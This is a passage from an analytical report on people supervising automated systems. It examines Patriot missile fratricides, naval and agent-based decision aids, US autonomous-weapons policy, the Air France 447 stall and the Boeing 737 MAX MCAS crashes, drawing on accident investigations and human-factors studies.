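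The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C flown by Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy, who was returning to his aircraft carrier. He was killed instantly. Even less human judgement went into this launch, according to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. Crews had been keeping their launchers on standby as a safeguard. When the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, an officer ordered a battery to make its launchers ready, apparently without realising that the system was in automatic mode and would then fire by itself. On this account, nobody made a separate decision to shoot, and the error was losing track of the system's mode. The driver who wrongly thinks the car has resumed steering makes a similar error, but here the machine had more control than the person thought.

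### Was it the training or the equipment?

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argues that people cannot supervise a system like Patriot without expertise, and that the Army's short courses and routine drills did not produce it. To overrule the computer within a minute, an operator has to know how it classifies objects, when it tends to be wrong and what normal air traffic looks like. Without this knowledge, an operator can only agree with the computer, so the system is fully automatic in practice even if a person presses the button.

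This fits the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition. False alarms that look like real attacks are rare, so crews get little natural practice with them, and drills in which every symbol is a genuine threat teach them to fire. The British board's findings support Hawley. The Register quoted a description of the crew as "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology", but the Ministry of Defence summary calls them fully trained. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on the threats they would meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

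The opposing view is that the equipment and procedures were mainly at fault. US Central Command's investigation blamed the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence, according to the American military's own report, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had followed the rules they were given. The British board also concluded that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented the shootdown, and it found other faults that had little to do with the crew's skill:

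- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft were using.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it reached headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery.
- The planners who set the return route had not allowed for where the Patriots were and which way they could fire.

These were easier to fix than a lack of expertise. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the board's findings recommended that every aircraft check its transponder with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure.

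The equipment best explains why this aircraft was in danger. But a human veto is meant to catch failures of identification, and Hawley explains why the veto did not work here. An expert might have asked who could have launched the missile, since anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft and Iraq's air force was not flying. Training alone would not have been enough, because even an expert would have struggled with one minute to decide and no proper link to headquarters.

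### TADMUS: displays for recognition

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It paid psychologists to find out how officers make decisions in a ship's combat centre before engineers designed new displays for them.

*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) reports interviews with experienced officers about air-defence incidents, using much the same method as the fireground study. The officers spent most of their effort working out what an aircraft was and what it intended. They did this by matching features to a familiar pattern in nearly nine cases out of ten, and by building a story in most of the rest.

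If that is how officers think, a display should help them see the pattern and notice when it is wrong. *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 1993), a guide for system designers, uses the Vincennes as an example of an uninformative interface. It also presents screens for Aegis crews, based on interviews about difficult incidents. One screen shows the trend in an aircraft's altitude, and another shows the trend in its range. Crowe had asked for a similar aid in 1988, a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

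The TADMUS prototype plotted an aircraft's altitude and range over time, so officers could see whether it was climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing, along with the assumptions each explanation required. This panel was meant to address the problem seen on the Vincennes, where an officer who thought an F-14 was attacking had to assume that it had switched off its radar, that its military code had vanished and that it was climbing for some reason. The panel would show all these assumptions together. The prototype also showed which planned actions were due as the aircraft came closer, but it did not recommend whether to fire.

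Morrison, Kelly and Hutchins (1996) tested the prototype in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness*, with eight teams of experienced naval officers working through simulated incidents. When they used it, the teams needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft and ships early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. These results are encouraging, though eight teams is a small sample. They are also more relevant to missing a real attack than to mistaking a harmless aircraft for an attacker, because a ship that defends itself more promptly is not necessarily less likely to shoot down an airliner.

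### R-CAST: software that follows the RPD model

TADMUS left people to recognise the situation themselves. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University used US military funding to build R-CAST, in which software agents act as members of the team and do some of this recognition. *Extending the Recognition-Primed Decision Model to Support Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2005) describes how it works.

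Each agent has a store of "experiences" taken from experts or from earlier trials. Each experience has the four elements of recognition in the RPD model: cues, goals, expectancies and actions. In one experience, the cues are that units are hostile, moving in parallel and heading for an airport. The goals are to protect the airport and speed up supplies, and the actions are plans for defending the airport and retreating to base.

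To recognise a situation, the agent compares the information it has with the cues of each stored experience and picks the experience with the most matches. If information is missing, it can send a scout or request it from a teammate. It then runs a crude version of mental simulation. It checks that the conditions for the plan hold, adds the plan's expected effects to its model of the world, and tests whether the goals would then be met. If not, it tries another experience.

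An agent that knows what decision a teammate is facing can send relevant facts unprompted. The decision-maker can also ask for a fact or subscribe to updates on it. Subscriptions matter most for expectancies, the events that should follow if the decision-maker has read the situation correctly, because the whole team can then watch for signs of a misreading.

If a crucial expectancy fails, the agent discards the match and searches all its experiences again. If a minor one fails, the agent refines the match by keeping the goal, considering some extra cues and changing only the part of the plan it has not yet carried out. The designers have to decide in advance which expectancies are crucial, and Fan and colleagues did not work out a general method for deciding this.

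This is a reasonable translation of the model, but counting matches has a weakness. Most of the cues on the Vincennes fitted both an F-14 and an airliner, so an agent loaded with that crew's experiences could easily have chosen the F-14. Avoiding that mistake would have depended on whether someone had marked "the aircraft descends" as a crucial expectancy.

### What the R-CAST experiments found

In the first experiment, Fan and colleagues compared six teams of three people with six teams of one person and three agents. The teams had to identify approaching units, destroy hostile ones and get supply trucks through. In some trials the units moved faster, which left less time for each decision. At low speeds both kinds of team destroyed every enemy. As the speed rose, the share of enemies destroyed fell sharply for the human teams and more slowly for the mixed teams. At top speed the task was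 almost impossible for people alone, but the mixed teams still destroyed 36% of the enemies. The mixed teams also delivered more supplies, though that difference could have been due to chance.

The person's only job in a mixed team was to tell the agent how the enemy units were moving and when their pattern changed. Agents did the rest at computer speed, so part of their advantage may have come from not having to click through menus. The person's reports were also the cue that most often showed that the agent's recognition was out of date. In a separate trial, the agent dropped its old plan every time the person reported a change promptly, but it could not detect the change itself.

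A larger experiment used a simulated city with roadside bombs, crowds and insurgents. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, Fan, McNeese and colleagues compared ten pairs of people with ten teams of one person and two agents. One agent replaced the intelligence officer. The other advised the human operations officer by colouring targets by priority and suggesting which units to send. New reports arrived every 15, 10 or 5 seconds and switched between types of threat.

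The mixed teams did better than the human pairs at every speed. When reports came every 15 seconds, they averaged 5.73 on the researchers' performance score, against 4.75. At 5 seconds the scores were 2.83 and 2.02, so the agents helped but did not remove the effect of time pressure. *RPD-Enabled Agents Teaming with Humans for Multi-Context Decision Making* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2006) is an earlier report on what appear to be the same teams. In that report, people with agents issued about 33 orders per session, compared with 24 for people without, and were less than half as likely to send the wrong units.

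The operations officer had to mark any schools, hospitals or religious buildings near the target with each order. In the mixed teams, the advising agent filled this in, but participants did not know that its information could be several seconds old. When the number of targets rose from medium to high, the human pairs missed fewer buildings, while the mixed teams missed more. The mixed teams still did better, but their lead shrank by more than half. Fan and colleagues believed that people were accepting the agent's suggestions without checking them against the map, which would be automation bias.

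*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) supports that explanation. In the study, 316 people worked on logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens, with computer advice that was sometimes wrong. Under time pressure, people relied too much on advice they saw before making up their own minds. The researchers suggest that deciding first and seeing the advice afterwards may help some people, but this takes longer, and a Patriot crew has only about a minute.

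None of the R-CAST experiments shows that the agents were useful because of the RPD model. The experiments compared the agents only with people alone, not with agents that used another method, and a simple program applying the same rules might have done as well. The participants were also not experts. Most were students in an officer-training programme, and the two teams of more senior personnel were not the best of the ten human pairs, which suggests that the task did not reward experience very much.

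### Cognitive Shadow: learning the experts' patterns

The R-CAST researchers had to write down their experts' knowledge as explicit experiences. Cognitive Shadow, a decision aid from a Canadian group that includes the defence company Thales, learns from examples instead. It records an expert's decisions and the information the expert had at the time, and uses machine learning to predict what that expert would decide in a new case. It can recommend an answer before the operator decides, or alert the operator when their choice differs from its prediction. A newer component is meant to flag cases where the model is likely to be wrong, so that the operator knows when to be sceptical.

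Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, have built a test of Cognitive Shadow, but so far they have measured only how people perform without it. Thirty-five people, mostly students, watched a simulated stretch of sea and classified 30 vessels per session as friendly, uncertain or suspect. They classified about 81% correctly. Their mistakes tended to understate the threat, the opposite of the error on the Vincennes. They correctly classified 97% of the friendly vessels but only about 70% of the suspect ones. In the next phase, participants will see Cognitive Shadow's recommendations, and in the phase after that they will also see its confidence level.

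So this study cannot yet show whether Cognitive Shadow helps. The task is also a limited test of learned expertise, because the correct answer came from counting warning signs, which any program can do. Up to two signs meant friendly, three or four uncertain, and five or more suspect. An aid that learns from people may also learn their shared mistakes. One trained on these participants might have picked up their reluctance to call a vessel suspect, and one trained on officers in the Gulf in 1988 might also have mistaken the airliner for an F-14.

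### What US policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials. Systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, much as Patriot and Aegis do, are exempt if an operator supervises them.

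The directive also covers several of the problems in these cases. It requires controls that trained operators can easily understand, that show the system's status and that come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Operators must be adequately trained in what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision or hours of practice. The department decides whether an operator with one minute, a symbol and no transponder signal can exercise an "appropriate" level of judgement.

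## Air France 447: an autopilot that disconnected without warning

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at about 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had briefly blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot had disconnected, and two co-pilots had to take over an aircraft that was flying level. Its engines and control surfaces worked throughout, but it hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

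The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, waited almost two years for the flight recorders, which lay 3,900 metres underwater. This section draws mostly on the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

An alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots knew at once that they had control. But they had no advance warning, and nothing in the cockpit showed why it had disconnected, so the handover was close to a silent loss of automation.

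### What the automation had been doing

The autopilot had been holding the aircraft at 35,000 feet and correcting for light turbulence, while a separate system, the autothrust, adjusted the engines to maintain speed. The pilots were supervising both systems, and their attention was mostly on the storms ahead.

Another layer of automation works even when a pilot is flying by hand. On an A330, the pilot moves a sidestick, and computers move the control surfaces in response. In the usual mode, called normal law, the computers also limit how far the aircraft can tilt, and they prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

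The computers get the airspeed from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect inside a probe faster than its heater melts them. This usually lasts a minute or two. On flight 447 the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers rejected the inconsistent readings, the autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the controls changed to a mode called alternate law.

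In alternate law the aircraft had a stall warning but no protection against stalling. The stick now worked the roll controls directly, which the pilot flying was not used to at that altitude. Pitch control felt much as before. In a conventional aeroplane, a pilot has to pull harder and harder to hold the nose up as the speed falls, and can feel that something is wrong. The A330's computers adjusted the tail automatically, so the pilot got no such cue.

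A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. A steeper angle gives more lift up to a point, beyond which lift falls and drag grows. A stalled aircraft can fall with its nose up and its engines at full power, because the air is reaching the wing from below. To recover, the pilot lowers the nose until air flows smoothly over the wing again, and accepts the loss of height. At the speed and height of flight 447, the normal angle of attack was only about 1.5 degrees below the one that sets off the stall warning.

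### Four minutes and 23 seconds

The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat was flying. He was 32 and had 2,936 hours of experience, less than half as much as the colleague monitoring him. The captain had not said explicitly which of them was in charge.

| Time since disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
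| 0:00 | Level at 35,000 feet, then starts rolling right | The pilot flying says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice | The monitoring pilot asks "What is that?" |
| 0:11 | Climbing | The monitoring pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| About 0:25 | Has been climbing at 6,000 feet a minute | The monitoring pilot asks for a descent; the pilot flying lowers the nose, but not enough |
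| 0:46 | About 37,500 feet; the stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds | The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 1:00 | Near its peak of 38,000 feet; all three speed displays are correct again, at 185 knots | The pilot flying keeps pulling |
| 1:37 | Back at 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute; the speed readings fail again and the warning stops | The captain returns |
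| About 2:10 | The warning starts again | The pilot flying pushes the nose down |
| 3:27 | Approaching 10,000 feet | Soon afterwards both co-pilots move their sticks at once |
| 4:23 | Hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up | |

The pilot flying took control almost immediately, and he had far more time than the driver in the motorway example. When the continuous stall warning began, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, lowering the nose would still have brought the aircraft back within its limits.

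The best response from the pilot flying would have been just a gentle correction to keep the wings level. In a simulation of the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

### Many alarms, but none that named the fault

Both co-pilots remarked on the problem with the speed readings within seconds. In the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model, recognising a familiar type of situation brings a typical action to mind, but that did not happen here. Neither co-pilot called for Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was to switch off the automatic guidance and set a known nose angle and thrust. These settings keep an aircraft at a safe speed even when nobody can read the speed.

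Both had practised it in a simulator within the previous six months, but at low altitude, in an exercise they expected, and with incorrect speeds that triggered no failure messages. On the night of the accident, many messages appeared in quick succession. The BEA thought this difference might explain why the pilots did not connect what they saw with what they had practised.

The messages listed consequences of the blocked probes, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change to alternate law. The computers had a specific check for blocked probes, and it had worked, but no message reported its result. One message gave a maximum speed but none gave a minimum, which could have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning.

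That warning was a synthetic voice repeating "stall" and a noise like a cricket. Neither co-pilot mentioned it. They had several reasons to doubt it, if they heard it at all. It had already sounded briefly twice. In normal law the aircraft cannot stall, so a pilot who had not taken in the change of mode could reasonably think the warning was false. The aircraft had also begun to shake. Pilots learned that shaking could mean either a stall or excessive speed, although on an A330 it happens only near a stall.

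The flight director, a display with bars that a pilot follows to stay on a planned path, may have made things worse. The bars had disappeared along with the speed readings, but they came back by themselves, now set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Following them meant keeping the nose up, when the correct response to the stall warning was to lower it.

### The warning that stopped at the wrong time

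The stall warning depends on small vanes that measure the angle of attack. At very low speeds the airflow may be too weak for a reliable reading, so the designers had the computers ignore the vanes below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, but the designers had not provided for a stall as deep as this one. The angle of attack passed 40 degrees, the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute.

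Later, when the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the measured speed rose, the vanes' readings became valid again and the stall warning came back. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up and the warning stopped. Someone judging each action by whether the warning sounded would have concluded that pushing was wrong and pulling was right. This is the opposite of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition needs.

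This flaw matters less than it may seem. The warning had sounded correctly for 54 seconds before it first cut out, and by then the aircraft was already in a deep stall. The BEA thought that only a very determined crew with a good understanding of the situation might still have recovered. The flaw probably did more to hinder the captain in working out what was happening than to prevent a recovery.

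The captain had been out of the cockpit and had to take over the problem from his co-pilots without having seen it develop. He came in within seconds of the warning stopping. The aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it, so he could not tell from the altitude that it had climbed and stalled in between. His colleagues said they had lost control and had "tried everything". To find the cause, he would have had to question them about the past minute and a half, and there was no time.

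### Would another crew have done the same?

To consider what would have happened with different pilots on board, the investigators examined 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all 13. There is no sign that any crew carried out the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four crews did not identify the problem correctly. The stall warning sounded on nine flights, and crews who had experienced such events often said they had thought the warning made no sense.

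But all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits. Their pilots mostly held a normal cruising attitude or descended a little, and then waited. Failing to recognise the fault was therefore common and survivable. Flight 447 crashed because its pilot, unlike the others, kept pulling back on the stick.

An earlier flight resembled the accident more closely. In 2003, after ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM, both pilots pulled their sticks back, one of them as far as it would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time they pushed the nose down hard. Their altitude varied by less than 600 feet over four rough minutes. Evidently, more than one pilot has reacted strongly at first, and such a reaction need not be fatal if the crew act on the next cue.

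Explanations of why the pilot flying kept pulling are still conjecture. The first pull is easy to understand, since he was startled, the aircraft was rolling, and the blocked probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet. The BEA suggested that he may have continued because he was concentrating on the roll, half-consciously acting on an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, or overloaded. Later he may have been following the flight director. He never said what he was trying to do, and the recorders did not store what his own display showed.

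He may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. Nearly a minute into the long stall warning he said "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes. Pulling the nose up would then have made sense as a way to slow down. In December 1974 the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 made that mistake after ice blocked their probes and their instruments showed a very high speed. They took the stall warning for the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast, tried to slow down, and stalled. On flight 447, though, the pilot flying had earlier selected full thrust, as pilots learned to do in a stall. He may have switched between the two explanations or never settled on either.

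The BEA concluded more broadly that designers' safety planning assumed pilots would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the unsteady flying made the fault harder to diagnose, and the crew flew worse because they had not diagnosed it. It was therefore a mistake to count steadying the aircraft and diagnosing the fault as two independent safeguards.

### Does practice help when the event is a surprise?

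A pilot in a simulator usually knows which failure is coming. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether this matters. They put 18 airline pilots through three emergencies that all of them had practised many times: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced each emergency both in its familiar training form and at an unexpected moment.

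The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergency came in its familiar form, but less appropriately and with much more variation when it came unexpectedly. The researchers concluded that routine training had given pilots plenty of practice in responding to emergencies but little in recognising them. Surprises in real flight may be even harder to handle, since pilots in a simulator study expect something to go wrong eventually.

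Pilots may also lose their skills because the autopilot does most of the flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and two colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking needed to fly by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

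This partly corrects Bainbridge's argument that long monitoring turns an expert back into a novice. At least these pilots had kept more of their manual skills than their cognitive ones. The co-pilots of flight 447 also had a simpler problem than lost skill, because they had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where small movements of the stick have large effects.

*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (2017), by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, distinguishes startle from surprise, two reactions that people often confuse. It describes startle as a fast physical reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and surprise as the reaction to finding that events do not match expectations. Startle passes quickly, but surprise lasts until the person finds a new explanation, which stress makes harder. On flight 447 the disconnection alarm may have caused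 both, but only surprise can account for confusion that lasted more than four minutes.

Landman's group then tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator for *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). Each pilot recovered from one expected stall and one unexpected stall. They followed the standard recovery steps less well when the stall surprised them, even though they knew the steps.

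Less predictable practice seems to help pilots handle surprises. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues trained two small groups of pilots to handle an aircraft with control problems. One group practised in a fixed, predictable way, while the other faced varied problems without knowing what was next. When a new problem then surprised both groups, the second group was better at applying its training. The study does not show how long the benefit lasts or how far it carries over to airline flying.

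The same group has also tried teaching crews a short mental drill for surprises: calm down, observe, outline the problem, then lead. In that trial, published in 2020, crews who had learned the drill made better decisions but were worse at the immediate response. Such a drill suits a hand-off in which the aircraft is stable and the crew have minutes to spare. When a driver has only a few seconds to take over a car, the drill could use up all of that time.

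### What changed in training and in court

In the summer of 2009, Air France gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that covered unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flying in alternate law and an approach to a stall. The industry also rewrote its stall procedure to put lowering the nose first. Before the accident, pilots learned to lower the nose and apply full thrust at the same time, and to lose as little height as possible.

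Regulators acted more slowly, partly because simulators could not reproduce a full stall. This was because manufacturers had supplied flight data only for the normal flight range. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration gave airlines until March 2019 to start training pilots in full stalls and in flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Since 2016, European rules have required airlines to train crews to prevent and recover from a loss of control. Crashes like this one are too rare for accident statistics to show how much the training has helped.

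The BEA also asked regulators to consider adding an angle-of-attack display and a specific message for blocked probes to the cockpit, and to review the 60-knot cut-off and the flight director's automatic return. These changes would give pilots the missing cues, while training can only help them manage without them.

The criminal case concerned how much responsibility Airbus and Air France bore for the crash. Both companies had known about the icing problem, and Air France had begun to replace that model of probe, modifying its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that they had been careless in some respects but that there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

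The Paris Court of Appeal heard the case again in late 2025 and reversed that verdict on 21 May 2026. It convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). The judges fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Under this ruling, the co-pilots' mistakes did not reduce the companies' responsibility. Airbus said it would appeal, according to Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026).

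## The Boeing 737 MAX: assuming pilots would recognise a fault in four seconds

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners crashed soon after take-off, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, the software did it again a few seconds later. Unlike the automation on Air France 447, which disconnected and left the pilots to fly, the 737 MAX software kept taking back part of the control. Boeing had certified the aircraft on the assumption that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond correctly within about four seconds.

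### How MCAS worked

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It also made the MAX handle so much like the previous model that pilots needed no new simulator training, according to the final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

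A 737 pilot has two ways to raise or lower the nose. Pulling or pushing the control column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the back of the stabiliser. Thumb switches on the control wheel move the whole stabiliser. Pilots call this trimming, and they do it to avoid having to keep pulling or pushing. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, it overpowers the elevators, and pulling on the column no longer holds the nose up.

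MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took just over nine seconds. The pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches. But using the switches also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still too high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started moving the stabiliser nose-down again.

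This was reasonable with a working sensor, because a persistently high angle of attack needs more correction. But when a sensor was stuck on a high reading, the cycle never ended. If MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 1.5, the aircraft would be one degree further out of trim after every cycle.

KNKT identified three ways the pilots could respond. They could stop using the thumb switches, which reset MCAS. They could trim all the way back every time. Or they could flip two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor, then turn a wheel by hand. Short presses on the thumb switches, which eased the force but didn't remove it, made matters worse.

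### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. The next morning the aircraft took off from Jakarta as flight 610, with 189 people on board.

| Time since lift-off | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The captain's control column is already shaking, which warns of a stall | The first officer reports that the two airspeed displays disagree |
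| 0:57 | Climbing | The captain asks for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, which pilots must know by heart; the first officer does not respond |
| 1:53 | The flaps finish retracting and the stabiliser moves nose-down for ten seconds | The captain pulls back, asks for the flaps again and trims nose-up |
| 4:37 | Flaps retracting again | The first officer finds the checklist for unreliable airspeed and starts reading it |
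| 4:47 | MCAS starts again and activates more than 20 times in the next six minutes | The captain trims against it each time |
| 10:14 | Near 6,000 feet | The first officer takes the controls at the captain's request |
| 10:53 | Descending at 1,900 feet a minute | The first officer says the aircraft is flying down; the captain, who is talking to air traffic control, says "it's ok" |
| 11:14 | The recording ends | |

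Extending the flaps had disabled MCAS for a couple of minutes. The crew apparently did not make the connection, because they retracted the flaps again without any discussion on the voice recorder.

For more than five minutes after that, the captain kept the aircraft at a roughly steady height by trimming nose-up for several seconds at a time. He did not tell the first officer he was having to do this. In the 50 seconds after the first officer took over, automatic trim ran nose-down for about 23 seconds and he trimmed nose-up for about ten. By the end he was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force (about 47 kilograms). Certification rules allow a pull of at most 75 pounds, and only briefly and with both hands.

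### The flight the day before

The same aircraft, with the same bad sensor, had flown from Denpasar to Jakarta the previous evening. That crew landed safely even though the control column shook from take-off, the displays disagreed, and the nose went down when they raised the flaps.

The captain of that flight had talked to the engineer beforehand and knew about the new sensor. When the warnings began, he compared the displays, decided that his own was wrong and gave the controls to the first officer, leaving himself free to watch. While the captain was reaching for the handbook, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving.

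The first officer complained that the column was too heavy. The captain saw that the stabiliser started moving by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After this happened a third time, he treated it as runaway trim, a fault that pilots learn to handle from memory, and used the cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser motor. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, which in RPD terms tested the expectancy he had formed. The nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he switched the motor off for good.

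Even so, this crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to work out what was wrong. The captain still did not know that MCAS existed. In his safety report he wrote that the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabiliser automatically, was "running to the wrong direction".

His entry in the aircraft's log mentioned the disagreeing displays and a warning light, but not the shaking column, the runaway trim or the cut-out switches. The engineer in Jakarta and the crew of flight 610 therefore lacked the best clues.

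### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its crew had a better chance of recognising the problem than the Lion Air crew, because nine days after the Lion Air crash the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a bad angle-of-attack reading, with instructions for pilots to use the cut-out switches.

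Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what happened next, using preliminary data. When the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain partly reversed this with the trim. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again. He reversed all of the second movement, but not what remained of the first. The crew then discussed the cut-out switches and used them.

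They had picked the right procedure, but the aircraft was still out of trim. With the motor off, they could correct it only by turning the wheel by hand, and the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and further out of trim. The engines were still at take-off thrust, so the speed kept rising. The crew found the manual trim did not work. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for the last time.

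### Where the four seconds came from

After the crashes, the FAA invited experts from NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the four seconds to FAA guidance for test flights. Test pilots who trigger a failure on purpose know it is coming, so under the guidance they wait before correcting it. They usually allow one second for an airline pilot to recognise the failure and three more to react.

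Manufacturers seemed to use this waiting period as a prediction of what airline pilots would do. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move little more than one degree, which a pilot could easily overcome.

The review found no studies that supported the guidance. The three-second figure went back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. But the review did find FAA studies in which private pilots had taken many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. Airline pilots in the experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams had also needed much longer than the guidance allowed, even for emergencies they were expecting.

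The assumption was less risky for the first version of MCAS. Boeing designed it for high speeds, where it could move the stabiliser only 0.6 degrees, which would take about two seconds at the same rate. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees. It told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazard in a simulator after this change and found no reason to reclassify it. But according to KNKT, no simulator test had included the full 2.5 degrees, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of the later software.

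### What the tests left out

Boeing tested an unwanted MCAS activation by making the stabiliser move in a simulator. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The engineers did not simulate a bad sensor reading, so its other effects did not appear. In both accidents, a bad reading also made the column shake and the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not considered, in either the simulator tests or the written safety assessment, how all these effects together would influence the pilots' choice of procedure.

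Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and decided that several were no worse than one, because they assumed that the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. The whole safety case therefore depended on a single prediction about pilots. If a crew did not do this, they would start the second cycle in a worse position than the first. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* describes a simulator session from December 2018 in which two uncorrected activations made the column "too heavy" to move.

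The prediction also affected the hardware. Boeing classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels. KNKT says the system would generally have needed two sensors at the next level, "hazardous". Boeing was in effect using the pilots' response as the backup for the single sensor.

### Why the pilots did not recognise runaway trim

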